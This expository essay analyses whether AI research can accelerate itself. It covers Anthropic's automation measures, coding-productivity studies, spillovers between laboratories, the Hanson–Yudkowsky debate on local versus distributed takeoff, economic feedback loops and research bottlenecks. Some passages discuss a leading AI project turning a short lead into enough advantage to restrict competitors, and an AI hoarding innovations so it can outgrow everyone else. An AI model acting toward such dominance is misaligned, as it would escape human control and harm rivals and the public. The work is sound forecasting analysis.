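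Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes another measure, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The company used internal records, including Slack messages, to place its AI research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

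Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, regards the figures as the clearest sign so far that AI can speed up the development of later models. However, the figures are shares of tasks, and the speed-up depends on how much human time each level saves. Suppose AL3 work takes half the human time it would take without AI, and AL4 work takes a tenth. If work that would take 100 hours without AI is all done at AL3, moving a quarter of it to AL4 would cut human time from 50 hours to 40, making the work 1.25 times as fast. If supervising an AL4 task takes as long as directing an AL3 task, the same move saves no human time.

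How far AI can go beyond coding depends partly on its research judgement. To test this, Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher was about to take a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51 percent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent of the time. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, although it measures a skill rather than research effort.

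Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never became good at choosing research directions, because each researcher could direct far more work. That would raise uplift. If people kept 5 percent of the work and AI did the rest without taking up any of their time, uplift would be twentyfold. But after that, doing the AI's 95 percent faster would save no more human time. Unless better AI also produced better results, s would be close to zero.

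### From writing code to finished software

Self-reported gains can be wrong. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mention earlier studies in which code-completion tools had modest or no measurable effects even though developers viewed them positively. Their own study measured output instead, at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

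He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To isolate AI's contribution, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to that of colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with continued use.

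Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with no limits on spending. In the simplest model, starting to use AI raised output by 42 percent on average. When He and colleagues compared these developers only with others who hadn't yet started, the effect fell to 14 or 18 percent, depending on the method, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. These stricter methods may understate an effect that grows with use.

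The study also couldn't determine how much of the gain came from better models, which is what s requires. Anthropic released three major models during the period, but an imaginary release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Part of the gain probably came from buying more AI labour, which depends on computing power, an outside input. AI laboratories are using more AI labour too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

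The extra code also needed reviewing. In the study by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic.

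In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for managing code, to see how much of the gain in coding reaches finished software. Many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the study compared AI users with similar developers from the same calendar week one year earlier.

Developers who used every generation of tools, including agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits (recorded sets of code changes), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in their total use during the first three months.

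Comparing successive tools comes closer to measuring s. Autocomplete, the earliest tool in the study, raised commits by about 40 percent and releases by 10 percent. Moving from autocomplete to the full set of tools therefore doubled commits, from 1.4 to 2.8 times the original level, but raised releases by 18 percent, from 1.1 to 1.3 times. An estimate of s based on commits would be about four times as high as one based on releases.

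Neither measures AI research directly. The study doesn't cover software that companies use only internally, such as a laboratory's training code, and it can measure quality only indirectly. Better evidence on s would come from the kind of randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues request, which would measure how much research productivity rises when a team gets a more capable model. Ideally, staff and computing power would stay the same.

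### Progress while laboratories keep hiring

A growing staff can also make AI's contribution look larger than it is. At the company He and colleagues studied, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per developer rose 2.1-fold, which implies that about 1.5 times as many developers were contributing. Attributing the whole increase to AI would credit it with the new developers' work.

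Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier AI laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. They cite similar growth rates from Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu for Anthropic and OpenAI between 2022 and 2024. These figures count all employees, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate. If human labour has a weight of one third, doubling or tripling the research staff raises research effort by 26 or 44 percent, even with no help from AI.

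Rapid progress during a hiring boom doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If r is 1, algorithmic efficiency could triple every year with k at zero and outside inputs tripling each year, or with k at 0.5 and outside inputs growing 1.73-fold each year.

A hiring freeze would help show how much progress depends on new staff. If r is 1, k is 0.5 and all outside inputs triple every year, algorithmic efficiency grows ninefold a year. If human labour has a weight of one third and the laboratory stops hiring but keeps adding computing power at the same rate, growth eventually falls to about 4.3-fold a year.

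### How k changes as AI replaces people

In the simplest model of automation, AI and human researchers are interchangeable, and labour is the only input to research. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and AI does the work of another 10. If algorithmic efficiency doubles and the laboratory buys no more chips, AI does the work of 20, and total labour rises from 110 to 120, or 9 percent. Once AI does the work of 900 people, another doubling raises total labour from 1,000 to 1,900, or 90 percent.

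For small improvements, s in this model equals AI's share of total labour. The table shows k at two values of r.

| AI's labour compared with human labour | s | k if r = 0.7 | k if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| The same | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 3 times as much | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| 5 times as much | 0.83 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 9 times as much | 0.9 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
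| AI does everything | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

If r is 1.2, k is 0.6 when AI and humans contribute equally, and it exceeds one when AI contributes more than five times as much as humans. If r is 0.7, k never exceeds 0.7, even after full automation. So we can't infer from a k below one today whether k will exceed one after full automation.

The interchangeable-labour model is a special case in which uplift determines s. If AI does three times as much work as humans, the uplift is fourfold and s is 0.75. Under this model, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would imply a k of 0.9 if r were 1.2. But in the coding example, an uplift of 1.3 came with an s of only 0.06, whereas the model would give 0.24. The results differ because the AI in the coding example can't move on to other work. As coding time approaches zero, further improvements save less and less. If each improvement instead lets AI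 take over new tasks, s can keep rising.

The need for experiments could also keep s low. If it held s at 0.5 even after AI had taken over all the labour, an r of 1.2 would give a k of only 0.6.

### Does AI have to be good at computer science first?

In the model with interchangeable labour, s rises gradually. Yudkowsky describes another possibility, in which AI contributes almost nothing to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as people can. Mice, he writes, would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice. Similarly, an optimising compiler, which makes other programs more efficient, doesn't produce an intelligence explosion when run repeatedly on itself. Human computer scientists would have to keep improving the AI until it could compete with them. In that case, s might stay near zero for years and then rise steeply, and a low k measured before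 the rise would be weak evidence about what would follow.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to think that less capable AI might be enough, which is that many weaker optimisations might achieve as much as a smaller number of expert ones. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or any understanding of computer science, although it needed a vast number of attempts. He cites a rough estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. An AI could be worse than human computer scientists at finding improvements but try many more of them, and it could search much more efficiently than natural selection. It could also use each improvement immediately to look for the next one, whereas natural selection produced *Homo erectus* but did not use that species' intelligence to plan further changes to DNA.

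Yudkowsky expects that an AI equivalent of von Neumann, thinking faster and exploring more ideas in parallel than human AI designers ever have, could start an intelligence explosion if one is possible at all. He treats this AI as a practical upper limit on the ability required. His median estimate is that it would take much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than this AI, though he says the estimate rests mostly on ignorance. Even the upper limit falls well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, since an AI could be excellent at computer science without surpassing people at everything else.

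Current AI is past the stage of contributing almost nothing, and some of its work resembles the many weaker optimisations Yudkowsky had in mind. In one project, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem about using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent over a combined 800 hours. However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the results, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

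Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Every model starts with the unimproved code, so the results show that newer models are better at optimisation but don't measure how much they could gain by starting from an earlier model's solution. Yudkowsky's argument depends on those further gains, because the weaker optimisations have to build on one another.

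## What changes when knowledge spreads or profits buy more computers?

A laboratory can have a k below one while its field has a k above one. The calculations so far followed a gain around a loop inside one laboratory. But a new training method may also help rival laboratories, whose discoveries then help the first, and a better model can earn money to buy more chips. An estimate of k that covers only the laboratory leaves out these longer loops. When the estimate covers more, some outside inputs, such as purchased chips, count as products of the loop. Anyone who gives a value of k should therefore say whether it applies to one AI system, one laboratory, the whole field or the economy.

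### Knowledge that its discoverer can't keep

The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on the observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. Two laboratories can use the same algorithm at the same time, but chips are rival because the laboratories can't both use the same chip at full capacity at once.

Knowledge is nonexcludable if its discoverer cannot keep others from using it. A method in a published paper is nonexcludable in practice unless a patent on it is enforced. A trade secret is excludable only until an employee takes it to another company or a rival works it out. When other people benefit from a discovery, economists call that benefit a spillover.

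When discoveries spread between laboratories, they cause two errors in estimates of k. The k measured for one laboratory leaves out the gains its discoveries bring to others, and the laboratory's measured progress includes gains from others' discoveries.

### Ten laboratories

Suppose a field consists of ten equal laboratories. When one of them becomes one percent better, that gain returns a further 0.3 percent at the same laboratory and 0.1 percent at each of the other nine. The laboratory's own k is 0.3. For the field as a whole, k is

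0.3 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.2.

The table follows a gain of one percent that begins at a single laboratory.

| Round | Percentage gain where the improvement began | Percentage gain at each of the other nine | Sum of the ten gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.172 | 1.728 |
| 4 | 0.209 | 0.207 | 2.074 |

In round 2, the original laboratory gets 0.09 percent from its own previous gain and another 0.09 percent from the gains of the other nine. If its managers looked only at their own results, they would see gains of 1, 0.3 and 0.18 percent and might conclude that the gains were shrinking toward zero, even though the total gain across all ten laboratories is growing by 20 percent per round.

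The opposite error is to credit a laboratory with all the progress it makes. Suppose all ten laboratories become one percent better in the same round, and each gains 1.2 percent in the next. Someone who attributed that whole gain to the laboratory's own AI would calculate a k of 1.2 and predict that the laboratory could accelerate on its own. If it lost access to the others' discoveries, a one percent improvement would lead to a gain of only 0.3 percent in the next round, then 0.09 percent and 0.027 percent in the rounds after that.

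Secrecy can therefore change the field's k. Suppose one laboratory stops publishing but continues to read what the other nine publish. The nine then have a joint k of 0.3 + 8 × 0.1, or 1.1. The secretive laboratory's gains settle at 12.5 percent more than each of the others', so it gets ahead, but the whole field accelerates less. If three laboratories keep their work secret, the remaining seven have a joint k of 0.9. The field can then no longer accelerate without outside help, even though no laboratory's own k has changed.

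### The dominant eigenvalue

We can add up the effects here because the laboratories are equal. For unequal laboratories, we need a matrix, a table that gives the gain each laboratory gets from a one percent gain at itself and at each of the others. Applying the matrix to any set of gains produces the next round of gains. In cases like this one, the gains eventually settle into fixed proportions, and every round after that multiplies them all by the same number. That number, the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, is the k of the whole group. In the example with ten equal laboratories, the gains become equal and the multiplier is 1.2.

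Suppose a one percent gain at either a leading laboratory or a follower gives that same laboratory another 0.5 percent in the next round. A one percent gain at the leader also gives the follower 0.6 percent, while a one percent gain at the follower gives the leader only 0.2 percent. The dominant eigenvalue is 0.5 + √(0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.85, so both laboratories' gains eventually shrink by about 15 percent per round. The follower's gains can still grow at first. If both laboratories become one percent better, the follower gains 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 percent in the next round, but the leader gains only 0.7 percent and so contributes less to the follower in the round after that.

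If the follower gave the leader nothing, the dominant eigenvalue would be 0.5. One-way spillovers help the laboratory that receives them, but they don't raise the group's k, because none of the gain returns to the laboratory that sent them.

### Countries that catch up and species that fall behind

Yudkowsky uses spillovers to explain why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead, as it should if knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent. He argues that knowledge crosses borders, so China could easily import what richer countries had already discovered. A follower's growth rate is therefore a poor measure of its own k. The comparison can't be used to measure the size of the spillovers, because China was also building factories and moving workers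 out of farming.

The ancestors of humans, by contrast, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky speculates that better brains may have increased the advantage of still better brains. Whatever the cause, the genes for better brains did not reach chimpanzees, and he writes that hominids would not have pulled so far ahead if genes had been passing between the species.

The ten laboratories resemble the countries. In the table, the original laboratory's gain exceeds each rival's by 1, then 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008. The difference shrinks to a fifth each round because a laboratory's effect on itself exceeds its effect on each rival by only 0.2. These differences add up to a lead of 1.25 percent, which then stops growing even as the field accelerates. For a lead to widen at an increasing rate, a laboratory's effect on itself would have to exceed its effect on each rival by more than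 one. With no spillovers, as between hominids and chimpanzees, an own k above one is enough.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who gets ahead

An intelligence explosion could therefore be local, with one project leaving all others behind, or distributed across many projects that advance together. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their blogs in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson thought historical trends made it worth watching for a transition, over several years, to world economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. But he called locality "the real sticking point" in his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

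Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest historical case he knew was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

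Hanson made a similar argument about AI. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modules it contains. If developers follow common standards and AI improves mainly by accumulating content, the whole sector can grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. A local takeoff would need a rapid series of powerful architectural insights. Hanson calculated that even twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it only about a million times as effective, which he considered nowhere near enough.

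Hanson also said that leaks and shared standards narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. One early form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal outcomes. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

Yudkowsky accepted these conditions but put more weight on how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to make its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools left their users' brains unchanged, whereas an AI could improve itself, so its effect might be far larger than UberTool's.

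He also expected spillovers between AIs to be small. If two AIs have very different designs, an improvement to one may not work in the other, much as a human can't install a better memory algorithm. As evidence, he noted that AI programs in 2008 shared little of what they had learned. Leading projects might also keep their research secret. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that if the returns are high enough, a seven-day lead could grow into a technological advantage large enough for the leader to restrict its competitors.

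The two positions also imply different incentives to share. In the distributed scenario, an AI gains more by selling an innovation to many others than by using it alone, just as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel than by keeping it to himself. Yudkowsky replies that an AI would have no reason to sell an innovation if it could soon use it to outgrow every possible buyer. His reply assumes very high returns, which Hanson disputes, so it isn't independent evidence for a local takeoff.

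By 2013, Yudkowsky still leaned towards a local takeoff, but he said two things had shifted him significantly towards regarding a distributed takeoff as "not completely unthinkable". Open-source chess programs had led to faster progress because developers shared their improvements, and he respected Hanson's argument that successful techniques would displace many incompatible approaches.

Later developments have weakened his point about incompatible designs. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and most large language models since then have used some version of it. Hanson's emphasis on content has found some support. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning it comes from better training data. But content doesn't necessarily spread, because a laboratory can pay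 for a private dataset and keep it to itself. AI would then depend on content, as Hanson expected, but with smaller spillovers.

Laboratories that learn of the same idea may not benefit from it equally, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that progress in pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training on text, multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year at the frontier scale but by only 1.5 at small scale. A small laboratory could copy every published method and still benefit less than a laboratory with more chips.

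### What a delay does

Spillovers also take time. A rough indicator of how quickly methods spread is the time open models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed ones. It is rough because the developers of an open model might make a discovery independently, which would shorten the lag without any spillover.

A delay in spillovers changes how fast the field accelerates, but not whether it does. In the ten-laboratory example, a laboratory's effect on itself adds 0.3 and the spillovers add 0.9, so gains grow by 20 percent per round if both arrive in the next round. If the spillovers take four rounds to arrive, the total is still 1.2, but gains eventually grow by only about 6 percent per round.

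The same delay also means a wider gap when progress is faster. If the leader's algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a laboratory six months behind has about 58% of the leader's efficiency. If the leader's efficiency grows ninefold every year, that laboratory has only a third. So when progress speeds up, the difference in what the laboratories' systems can do can grow even if the lag stays at six months.

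### Earning money for hardware

Even a project that kept all its discoveries secret would probably need to trade. Hoffman argues in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that recursive self-improvement produces a single dominant AI only if self-improvement is the fastest route to progress. If an AI could improve faster by working for others and buying what it needs, its progress would depend on progress in the wider economy.

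In Hoffman's model, an AI's intelligence depends on its hardware and software. The AI divides its effort between earning money to buy hardware and improving its own software. If hardware and software matter equally, it should split its effort evenly, whatever the price of hardware. If software matters twice as much, it should put two thirds of its effort into software.

The effects of the two loops add together. Suppose a one percent improvement in software makes the AI 0.6 percent more capable, and so does a one percent increase in hardware. With hardware fixed, the software loop has a k of 0.6, so growth slows. If the AI also reinvests its earnings in hardware, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is above one, so growth accelerates. The model assumes that more work always earns proportionally more money and that the AI can buy as much hardware as it can afford, which becomes less plausible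 as the AI's purchases grow.

Hoffman also considers borrowing, assuming that outside investors can fund hardware but can't supply software improvements. With enough outside money, the AI therefore devotes all its own work to software while investors pay for the hardware. AI laboratories are now in a similar position, since, according to Cunningham and colleagues, outside investment rather than revenue finances most of their spending.

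### The condition with economic loops

Cunningham and colleagues add such loops to their model of AI research. More capable AI raises economic output, and part of that output pays for computing power and data that further improve AI. Output can mean a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. They consider it self-evident that the loop through company revenue is already happening, and note that it could speed up AI progress without much effect on the wider economy.

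Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds three channels. In the notation of the earlier sections, it is

k + y(c + d) + y × a × r × w > 1.

The core research loop contributes k. The second term accounts for money spent on training compute and data. Here y is the percentage rise in output, or revenue, from a one percent rise in capabilities, c is the percentage rise in capabilities from one percent more training compute, and d is the percentage rise in capabilities from one percent more data.

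The third term covers spending on computing power for research. Better algorithms raise capabilities (a), capabilities raise output (y), and output pays for chips that run experiments and AI researchers. Those chips have a combined weight w in research effort, and the returns to research, r, determine how much the extra effort improves algorithms.

Suppose, for example, that r is 1 and that, in the earlier formula for research effort, AI's weight is 0.5 and the chips' combined weight is 0.7. Then k is 0.5. Suppose also that capabilities rise one for one with both algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and don't depend on data. The result then depends on how much revenue a better AI brings in.

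| Rise in revenue from a one percent rise in capabilities | Core research loop | Training compute | Computing power for research | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 percent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 percent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.18 |

At 0.4 percent, each channel is below one on its own, but together they exceed one. Showing that the research loop has a k of 0.5 would show only that AI can't accelerate without more hardware. The formula assumes that computing power and data accumulate in proportion to output. It also assumes that algorithmic improvement isn't already self-sustaining through earlier discoveries alone, and that the loop through training compute and data isn't already self-sustaining either.

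The condition is a special case of a general result by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in the 2026 working paper *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, which studies networks where progress in one area can speed up progress in others and economic output feeds back into all of them. Cunningham and colleagues apply the result using a table with a row and a column for each of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, data, experimental compute and the computing power that runs AI researchers. Each entry shows how many percent faster one of these accumulates when there is one percent more of another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above one.

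This table measures the speed of accumulation, whereas the one for the ten laboratories measured the gains that eventually return. The dominant eigenvalue and the sum of the three channels pass one at the same point but generally differ elsewhere. So the 0.84 in the illustration means growth can't sustain its own acceleration, but we can't put it into 1/(1 − k) to forecast how fast AI will improve.

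### A company can buy chips that a field can't

A wider boundary doesn't always raise k, because two laboratories can't both use the same chip's full capacity at once. Cunningham and colleagues' version for a single company assumes that the company's purchases don't substantially change prices. If every laboratory tries to buy more chips and manufacturers can't quickly make more, prices rise, and one laboratory's extra chips come partly out of the others' supply.

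In the example of the ten laboratories, a one percent gain at one laboratory might bring in enough revenue to buy chips that raise its own progress by 0.4 percent. If this leaves the other nine with fewer chips and lowers each one's progress by 0.03 percent, the net effect on the field is 0.4 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.13. A study of the first laboratory alone would find a strong economic loop, but losses at the others would offset most of its gain. Over a longer period, high chip prices can lead manufacturers to build more factories, which strengthens the field's economic loop.

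### How slow are the economic loops?

Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they are slower than the research loop. A laboratory can use a better algorithm in its next experiment, but before revenue can improve AI, customers have to adopt a product and pay for it, and the company has to obtain chips and put them to use. The loop that runs through GDP also requires AI to raise output across the economy, and the evidence for this is still weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and others in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 percent over the next three.

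Investors can shorten the delay by paying for chips before the revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest that y could measure how much more money a laboratory can raise, from customers or investors, when its AI improves. This loop could be much stronger than the one through GDP, but it depends on what investors expect. If they lose confidence, the laboratory's budget can shrink even while its AI keeps improving.

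A slow loop can still turn a process that would fizzle out into one that accelerates, as the delayed neutrons did in the Chicago reactor. Suppose the research loop returns 50 percent of each gain after three months and the economic loops return another 60 percent after two years, for a total of 1.1 times the original gain. If everything returned after three months, the gains in each round would double in less than two years. With the two-year delay, they take about eight and a half years.

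## How do bottlenecks change k?

Bottlenecks make k fall as progress continues. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits overall progress however much the others improve. If better AI raises some inputs to research and leaves others fixed, each further gain in AI eventually adds less to research effort. A self-improvement loop can therefore start with k above one, speed up for a while and then slow down.

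### When AI speeds up only part of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 of them. Even if those 90 days shrink to nothing, the other ten remain, so the project can go at most ten times faster. Most of the saving comes from the first speedups. If AI does its part nine times as fast, the project takes 20 days. Speeding up that part by another factor of nine saves only about nine more days.

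Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to algorithms. Suppose training an AI system requires two processes whose computing costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed, the overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If AI can improve only the second process, a one percent rise in A₂ raises A by A₁/(A₁ + A₂) percent. That is 0.5 percent when the two efficiencies are equal, and 0.1 percent once A₂ is nine times A₁. Starting from equality, A can at most double, because the first process initially uses half the resources and doesn't become more efficient.

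This fraction enters k, since a gain in A₂ has to raise A before it can help research:

k = r × s × A₁/(A₁ + A₂).

Here r is the returns to research on the second process. The table uses r = 2 (λ = 1 and β = 0.5) and s = 1, with all outside inputs fixed. A₂ starts at a ninth of A₁, so the second process accounts for 90 percent of the cost, as in the 100-day example.

| A₂ compared with A₁ | Percentage rise in A from one percent more A₂ | k | Growth rate of A₂ (start = 1) | Growth rate of A (start = 1) |
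|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| One third | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 times | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.40 |
| 9 times | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.11 |

Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. The second process improves faster and faster until k falls to one. Growth in overall efficiency peaks earlier, when k is still 1.5, because a shrinking share of each gain reaches A. Someone who measured k as 1.8 at the start and assumed it would stay constant would predict runaway growth, but overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold.

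The spurt would continue only if AI also started improving the first process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run on less computing power, and least with new architectures, where testing takes many.

A spurt can also end because the part being improved reaches its own limit. Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, are one example. If they are 50 percent efficient, AI can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

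AI progress as a whole must have a ceiling. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that r must eventually fall below one as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that growth in finite natural systems usually bends into an S-shaped curve long before it could become infinite. But they say nobody knows when this would happen in AI research. If it happened only after a millionfold gain, it would make little difference to the early years of an intelligence explosion.

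### Substitutes and complements

How severe a bottleneck becomes depends on how well other inputs can replace the scarce one. Economists describe this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For cognitive labour L, whether human or AI, and experimental computing power E, it reads

R = [γ E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The constant γ sets the importance of experiments, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise one percent relative to the price of computing power, a cost-minimising laboratory will use σ percent more computing power per worker. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below one, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. At σ = 0, extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing. At σ = 1, each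 input keeps a constant weight, as in the earlier formula for research effort.

Suppose AI does all the labour, r is 1.4, γ is 0.5, and experimental computing power stays at 1. Then k starts at 0.7 for any value of σ. The table shows how k changes when better algorithms multiply AI labour by 10 and then by 100.

| AI labour | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
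| 1 | R = 1, k = 0.7 | R = 1, k = 0.7 | R = 1, k = 0.7 |
| 10 | R = 1.8, k = 0.13 | R = 3.2, k = 0.7 | R = 4.3, k = 1.06 |
| 100 | R = 1.98, k = 0.01 | R = 10, k = 0.7 | R = 30, k = 1.27 |

If AI and other research inputs are complements, research effort never exceeds 2 and k falls towards zero. If they are substitutes, AI's weight in research rises towards one, which raises k above one.

A laboratory can ease the bottleneck by moving chips from AI researchers to experiments. Suppose it starts with half its chips for each. In the column for complements, once algorithms are 100 times as efficient, the best division of the chips raises research effort from 1.98 to 3.3. The limit on research effort rises from 2 to 4, but effort can't exceed that unless the laboratory buys more chips, for instance with its revenue.

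### Can automation outrun the bottleneck?

The scarce input may be human labour, in which case AI can remove the bottleneck by learning the remaining tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of complementary tasks, with people moving to those that AI can't do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research effort can't exceed

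L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers. At σ = 0, automating 90 percent of the tasks allows at most ten times the research, the same limit as in the example of the 100 days. That limit already assumes that people spend all the time they save on the remaining tenth. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's preferred value, the limit is about 370 times, because a large amount of automated work can partly make up for the rest.

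Each newly automated task raises the limit, but reaching it takes AI labour, which runs on chips. If the supply of chips is fixed and AI doesn't use them more efficiently, automating more tasks leaves less AI labour for each one. Self-sustaining acceleration in this model therefore requires both that AI take over new tasks fast enough and that its efficiency at the tasks it already does rise fast enough.

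Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The central estimates of the returns to research, which must exceed one, are 3.45 for automation and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded one in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs, but Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a firmer result.

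The estimate for automation depends on the assumption that AI keeps taking over the same fraction of the remaining work, however difficult that work is. If there were some tasks AI could never learn, even just one percent of them, the limit would stop rising. The model also leaves out computing power for training and experiments, and critics most often expect experiments to be the bottleneck.

### Can labour replace experiments?

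Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for labour and experimental computing power. They gathered data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and computing power used for training at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to labour during that time, so they could check how much more of it companies used per employee in response.

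Two fitted versions of the CES function give different estimates of σ. The first measures raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean perfect complements.

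The two estimates conflict because frontier models grew so quickly. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. In the first estimate, which measures units of computing power, companies shifted their spending towards an input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. In the second, which measures near-frontier experiments, they spent more on an input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace it.

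If the second version is right, AI's weight in research falls towards zero as AI labour becomes abundant, and k falls with it. Whitfill and Wu calculate that, with computing power fixed, algorithmic progress could then accelerate only if past discoveries made new ones easier to find. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers would already be enough to accelerate progress, which they consider fairly implausible.

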